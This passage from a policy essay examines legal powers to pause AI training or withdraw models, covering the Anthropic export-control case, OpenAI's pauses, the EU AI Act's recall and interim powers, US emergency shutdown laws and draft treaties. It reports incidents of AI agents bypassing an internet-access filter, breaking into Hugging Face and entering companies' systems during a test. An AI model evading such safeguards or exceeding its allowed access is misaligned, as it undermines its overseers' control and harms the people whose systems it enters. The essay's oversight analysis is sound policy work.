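The case better supports the narrower point that a company can obey an order only with the controls it has. The partial return of access on 26 June fits this. Mythos's customers were known organisations, so Anthropic could restore the approved ones from a list, but it had no such list for the vast number of people who used Fable. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy during the dispute to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. That might make a future order more precise, but only if very many people hand over information they would probably prefer to keep private.

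The same problem would arise with a training job if the provider couldn't tell which machines the job was using. An inspectorate should therefore ask the provider what it can separate, and how quickly, before settling the wording of the order. This takes one phone call, which could be made even on a day as rushed as 12 June. If the provider needs two days to build a control, the inspectorate can decide whether the wider stop is worth imposing for those two days, and can write the order so that the narrower stop applies from the third.

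### OpenAI's partial pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The pauses suggest that a developer can stop one category of training and leave the rest running. No authority ordered them, so OpenAI chose their scope and there is no legal basis to examine.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased Astra model that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, it said it had also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra began to reach customers less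 than a week later.

Whether these pauses covered a piece of work depended on its purpose and safeguards, and the biggest run was identified by name. A compute provider would have struggled to make these distinctions because it usually can't see what a job is for. The pauses are therefore good evidence that an order addressed to a developer can be narrow, but they offer little evidence about an order addressed to its provider. The public also relies mainly on OpenAI's account of what stopped.

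The August pauses didn't end the problem. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, without setting an end date. A narrow halt was feasible both times, but by September OpenAI had evidently decided that stopping one run was not enough.

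### What a handful of public cases can show

The Irish and Brazilian cases show that a regulator can halt training on particular data within days, without access to the chips. If OpenAI's account of its pauses is accurate, a large developer can pause some of its training while continuing the rest. The Anthropic case shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a model in an evening, using a law written for another purpose.

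These cases are known only because they became public, so they can't be used to estimate how often such measures are mistaken or how long they normally last. Export-control letters are confidential by default, and this one came to light because a famous product vanished. Informal halts are even harder to detect. In June 2024 Meta postponed its European AI training after the Irish regulator asked it to, without an order, and a smaller company could do the same without anyone outside noticing. There may be many more halts than the known ones, and those may have gone better or worse.

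These cases are also weak evidence of how a developer with something to hide would respond. X, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all easy to find, and none denied the basic facts of what it was doing. Each had a large business to protect and settled with the authority, or at least met its conditions, within two months. Courts tested almost nothing, because the Irish case ended in undertakings, the Brazilian case in a compliance plan and the American lawsuit in a withdrawal. Someone secretly training a prohibited model on their own chips would have far less reason to negotiate and might just keep training.

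## When a broader shutdown is justified

If a developer ignored a suspension and kept training, an inspectorate might have to shut down the whole building, which would also cut off everyone else who uses the site. To justify this, the inspectorate needs either strong evidence that no narrower measure will work or a specific emergency power that lets it act on less proof when harm is imminent.

### What a shutdown adds to a suspension

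Suppose the 1,024 chips in the earlier example are in a data centre with 20,480 chips, and 19 other customers each rent 1,024 of the others. At $2 per chip-hour, idling the suspect's chips for ten days costs about $490,000. Shutting down the whole data centre for ten days costs about $9.8 million, and 95% of that comes from idling the chips of customers who are not under suspicion.

A broader shutdown also stops whatever the other customers were using the chips for. A film studio can render its scenes next week, but a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans needs it today. Customers with spare capacity at another site may be able to switch within minutes. Small companies often have none, so they would probably suffer most.

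Taking a model off the market leaves the chips available for other work, but everyone who built a product on the model loses access to it at once, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

A shutdown can also destroy evidence. Cutting the power to a building erases the machines' memory and may stop the cameras, door records and network monitors that would show what the operator did next. An order should therefore cover only the chips that do the computing, and require storage, security systems and monitoring equipment to stay on.

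Restarting takes longer than stopping. Engineers have to bring back the cooling, network and storage before any job can run, and some machines will fail to start. Each customer then has to find its last checkpoint and confirm that its files are intact.

A sudden shutdown can disturb the electricity grid, which has to match supply to demand constantly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load to disconnect almost simultaneously, and voltage and frequency rose on the surrounding grid. A single building usually draws much less, but a shutdown order should still let engineers reduce the load over half an hour or so.

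### When nothing narrower will work

Under the decision rule, a shutdown needs much stronger evidence if a suspension would also stop the run. The inspectorate therefore has to show both that the run is probably prohibited and that only a shutdown would stop it.

Investigators can often establish the second point, that a narrower suspension won't work, within hours. After the provider suspends the job, the same pattern of network traffic might appear on another group of chips. The operator might refuse to identify the machines, or its engineers might try to separate one customer from another and report that they can't. A refusal isn't strong evidence of guilt, since the operator may be following a cautious lawyer's advice, but the suspension fails whatever the reason.

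Even then, the provider has options short of stopping every job. It could halt every job in the building that uses more than 64 chips, which would leave many ordinary services running. It could also search for the suspected job by halting one group of 1,024 chips at a time. A large synchronised job stalls when some of its chips stop, so its regular pattern should disappear from the building's power readings when engineers halt the right group. Twenty halts of five minutes each would take less than two hours. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real cluster. It would crash some innocent customers' jobs, but they would lose minutes or hours of work instead of days.

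These steps need the operator's help. If the operator is the suspect and refuses to cooperate, the inspectorate may have to send its own engineers into the building. If the power company disconnects the site, a nearly complete training run could still finish, because large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or more.

### What the EU can do to a model on the market

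The EU's AI Act contains one of the most explicit powers in any law now in force to remove an AI model from the market. This power covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, like the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office is meant to use in sequence.

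Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 101, a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives the same figures, but Christoph puts the maximum at 1% or €7.5 million.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself when the documents are insufficient to judge whether the company is complying, or when the office is investigating a "systemic risk", meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists may prompt such a test.

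Article 93 contains the power closest to a shutdown. The Commission may ask a company to:

- comply with certain duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also tries to disable or retrieve copies already in use. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for measures that reduce a risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are subject only to the article's general condition that the Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate".

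The legal test is vaguest for the most severe measures, such as a recall. On the wording alone, the Commission could request a recall without first evaluating the model or holding talks with the company. The recall must be "necessary", which rules it out if a safety fix would work, but the wording doesn't specify how sure the Commission must be that the danger exists. EU courts would probably require solid evidence for such a severe measure, but companies can't know in advance how much.

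### The first requests and the talk of recalls

The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026, within a month of gaining these powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, while *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives only the end of August.

Accounts also differ on who received the requests. Mondaq describes one set on safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. None of these accounts mentions a request about a particular training run.

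On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents by saying it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control. According to Cornelißen, who quotes the news agency AFP, he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". He did not announce that the Commission would use this power. The phrase "extreme cases" is his own and does not appear in Article 93, so it does not bind the Commission.

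### Interim measures before a finding

Article 93 of the EU AI Act has no special procedure for emergencies, but the European Commission added one in the procedural rules it adopted in July 2026. Article 5(3) of those rules lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. Such an order requires both a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The rules explicitly allow the Commission to keep a model off the market.

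Article 5(3) sets a clearer threshold than Article 93, but it has no time limit and doesn't require the Commission to hear the company first. A company does get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Technology companies had objected to the power before the Commission adopted it. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association, argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not against the models inside them. It also warned that removing a model could break many products that depend on it, and that an order might not work for models whose weights anyone can download. If the Commission kept the power, CCIA Europe wanted it to hear from companies first and to require evidence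 of a "direct and immediate" risk.

The Commission extended the deadline for answering preliminary findings from the 14 days in its draft to 21, but it added neither of those protections to the interim power. The legal objection is reasonable, because the Commission made the rules under two provisions of the Act, one about arranging evaluations and the other about procedures for fines, and an emergency ban on selling a model does not obviously fall under either. But Article 93 already lets the Commission ask for a restriction or withdrawal, so a court might decide that Article 5(3) only lets it use an existing power faster. Until a court rules, a company that received such an order would have a plausible ground for challenging it.

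### Why these powers do not reach most training

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If that means the Commission can inspect any model in training, the claim goes further than the Act. Article 2 covers companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, and excludes research, testing and development before release (text as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

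Under the Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so officials may hear about a very large run before it ends. Article 5(3) could then keep the finished model off the European market. But neither provision lets the Commission stop the training itself, and a developer who planned to use the model only privately or outside Europe would lose little. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also inspect premises, but this power applies to certain AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such.

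This gap matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares also reports that legal experts are questioning how far the EU's powers extend. Those powers barely apply to suspected prohibited training runs.

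### Emergency powers in mines, workplaces, food and nuclear power

For decades, American safety law has allowed orders that stop work before anyone has proved a violation, and five of these powers are useful comparisons. Two of them, in the Mine Act of 1977 and the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, cover dangers to workers. Two more, in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hold suspect food and suspend a food facility. The fifth lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make an order to a nuclear operator effective immediately.

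| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine withdrawal order | A condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it | An inspector at the mine | Until an inspector finds that the danger has ended | An independent commission, if the operator applies within 30 days |
| Workplace injunction | A danger of death or serious injury too urgent for normal enforcement | A federal judge, at the Labor Department's request | Five days at most if the employer had no notice; otherwise the court decides | The court itself |
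| Food detention | Reason to believe that food is adulterated or misbranded | An FDA officer, with a senior official's approval | Up to 20 days, or 30 if the FDA needs time to go to court | The FDA must decide an appeal within five days, or the order lapses |
| Food facility suspension | A reasonable probability that its food will cause serious harm or death | The head of the FDA personally | Until the FDA lifts it | A hearing within two business days |
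| Immediate nuclear order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | The NRC | Until a further order | The operator can ask a hearing officer or board to set aside its immediate effect |

The mine inspector has the most freedom to order a shutdown because an inspector who sees a cracked roof can judge the danger on the spot, and ordering people out protects those standing under it. The inspector must also decide how much of the mine is dangerous and clear only that part. Nobody can tell that a model is dangerous by looking at the chips it runs on, so an AI inspector acting alone shouldn't have the power to close a building.

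The workplace model fits better because a judge has to agree. The statute also makes a sensible exception for people who must be present to fix the danger, stop work safely, or keep a continuous process ready to resume. In a data centre, this would let engineers save checkpoints and keep the cooling running.

Food detention has the best protection against delay by the authority. If the FDA doesn't hold a hearing and decide an appeal within five days, the order ends automatically. In most administrative appeals, the order stays in force however long the authority takes to decide.

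Shutdowns under the two powers without an end date can have lasting effects. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The evidence was good and the order was probably right, but the first reactor didn't restart for about two years. In 2012, after a salmonella outbreak, the peanut-butter producer Sunland became the first company to have its facility suspended under the FDA power in the table. The FDA restored its registration within weeks, but the company filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. The outbreak and a large recall had also damaged its business, so the bankruptcy can't be blamed entirely on the suspension.

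All five powers depend on a definition of the danger. The mine statute's definition of "imminent" is particularly useful because it compares the time until the harm with the time needed to correct the problem. For AI training, an equivalent test would be whether irreversible harm is likely before a court could act or a narrower order could take effect.

By that test, an approaching finish date doesn't justify a broader shutdown on its own, because a completed model doesn't hurt anyone while it sits in storage. The inspectorate would need a reason to expect that someone will copy the weights out of reach or put the model to dangerous use, and that cutting the network connections won't prevent this. The nuclear rules give operators a helpful ground for challenge, which is that an order's immediate effect rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence.

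### Proposals for switching AI off

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, including any still in training. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, so it would not have covered the 29-day run in the earlier example, which used 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut off the resources a customer was using to train or run such models.

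California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. They would have had to write down in advance the conditions under which they would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, doesn't require a shutdown capability.

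Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as introduced in 2022, would have let a minister order a company to stop using a "high-impact" AI system, or stop making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created a serious risk of imminent harm. This is a recognisable emergency test because it requires both evidence and urgency. But the clause set no expiry date, and the minister expected to hold the power was also responsible for promoting Canadian industry. The power covered the use and supply of AI systems, but not their training. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

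American lawmakers returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports proposals for a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down their models in the face of severe risks. Like SB 1047, these proposals would make a shutdown order easier to obey, but legislators would still have to decide who may give the order and on what evidence.

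### Article XII and force as a last resort

The MIRI draft treaty goes much further than any of these bills. Article XII lets a member country seize chips, and also allows sabotage and military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is building artificial superintelligence in breach of the treaty or will do so imminently. The target can be a country that never joined.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits when and how a country may attack. Except in an emergency, the country must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the targets and commits it to stop under stated conditions. It may not seize territory or try to change a government. The treaty's governing council reviews every action afterwards.

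These limits are weaker than they look. One country can decide alone that the evidence is credible, and the review begins only after the damage is done. If that country is the United States or China, it also sits on the council that judges its conduct. Under the draft, other members must also not retaliate, but that rule wouldn't bind a country outside the treaty if its data centre were destroyed.

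Article XII sets a low evidence standard for letting a country bomb a building. It sounds almost the same as the standard the FDA had to meet until 2011 to hold a shipment of food for a few weeks, which was "credible evidence or information" of a serious threat to health. Article XII's standard would also be hard to meet honestly, because the evidence has to concern the purpose of the work, which telemetry can't show.

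Scher and colleagues reply that countries already attack facilities that frighten them, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, and that no treaty can prevent this. They argue that stating the conditions for force openly might deter violators and make it harder to invent a pretext. They also hope that the draft's short deadlines for queries and inspections will persuade countries to wait for an answer. These are fair reasons to write rules about force, but they don't explain why the threshold should be so low. A treaty could require corroboration from two independent sources without weakening deterrence much.

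The draft also provides for a shutdown without evidence of wrongdoing. Under Article VII, the operator must power off chips if the treaty's technical body concludes that it can't be sufficiently sure they are not doing prohibited work. The treaty could also require a remote switch on the chips. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat plants may not slaughter animals without government inspectors present, so there are already businesses that can operate only under continuous supervision.

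In the first years of such a treaty, this power could matter more than Article XII. Scher and colleagues accept that today's remote monitoring probably has security holes, and that chips would have to stay off until the technology improved unless inspectors were on site. A shortage of inspectors could therefore close a data centre whose owner had done nothing wrong. That might be acceptable if owners agreed to the condition before building, but it would be a harsh surprise for the owner of an existing data centre.

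### How dangerous it is to wait

Supporters of a strong emergency power can point out that a fast training run may take little more than a day, and that an operator who controls access to the site can spend that day disputing a warrant. Courts and regulators rarely act that quickly. Hamish Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Soares in September 2026 that recent incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate", and that even staff at AI companies felt powerless to control the pace of change.

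A fast training run is mainly a reason to suspend that run quickly. It justifies closing the whole building only if the inspectorate can't find the run or can't make the operator stop it. An emergency law should therefore require less proof that a run is prohibited, but still require the inspectorate to show that narrower measures have failed or would fail.

Errors are also more likely in an emergency, when officials may have only one source and no time to check it. By the Commission's count, in July 2026 the AI Office had only 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Few regulators could assemble the right engineers in the middle of the night, and a tired official with an alarming report may find it safer to order a shutdown than to risk blame for a disaster.

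Political pressure can distort the decision in both directions. A government that dislikes a company can use a vague power against it. A government may also avoid a justified shutdown for fear of retaliation. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened "a very big price". The Commission would presumably expect a worse reaction if it recalled a leading American model, even with excellent evidence.

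An emergency power is worth having for the few cases in which a dangerous run is nearly complete, someone could soon put the model out of reach, and the operator can't or won't stop the run. Even then, using the power should require at least reasonable suspicion about an identifiable run. Extending it to every "serious AI risk" would make it easier to invoke in an unforeseen crisis, but also easier to abuse in an ordinary dispute.

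### Terms for a shutdown order

The head of the inspectorate should have to sign the order personally, as the head of the FDA must for a food facility. The written reasons should identify the rule and the suspected run, explain why a suspension won't work, and list the conditions that would end the shutdown. The public statement that Article XII requires is a good model for the list of conditions. Even if secrecy is necessary, the other customers should receive the facts they need to plan.

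The order should lapse after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it. The judge could extend it to five days in total, the same limit as for a workplace order made without notice. By then investigators should have found the suspected machines, and an ordinary suspension can replace the shutdown. If they haven't, the judge should require new evidence before allowing a longer shutdown. Five days may be too short for an enormous site with a hostile owner, but an open-ended order would remove most of the pressure to search quickly.

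Essential services need an exemption that takes effect as soon as the shutdown begins. The MIRI draft requires only that harm to these services be limited "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which a determined commander could satisfy by doing very little. Providers could instead keep a list, agreed in advance with the inspectorate, of customers whose loss of service could endanger life. These customers would keep enough chips to operate but not enough for a large training run, and the provider should monitor those chips closely for a disguised training job.

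The building should restart in stages as investigators clear each part of it:

- Storage, cooling and monitoring never stop.
- Customers with small jobs and a known history return within hours.
- Customers with large jobs return once they have declared work that the provider can check.
- The suspect's chips return last, under the terms of a suspension.

Staging can greatly reduce the cost. If all 19 innocent customers in the example lost a full day, they would lose about $930,000 of chip time at $2 a chip-hour. If they returned after 12 hours on average, the loss would be about $470,000.

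The state should compensate those customers whether or not the suspicion turns out to be right, because they lose the same amount in either case. Similarly, when an inspector closes a mine under American law, the operator must pay the idled miners for the rest of their shift and up to four hours of the next one, even if the operator later challenges the order successfully. For a data centre, the state could pay the customers first, then recover the money from the developer if it finds a violation. Because lost business is hard to value, the law might set a fixed daily sum and let customers with larger losses prove them in court.
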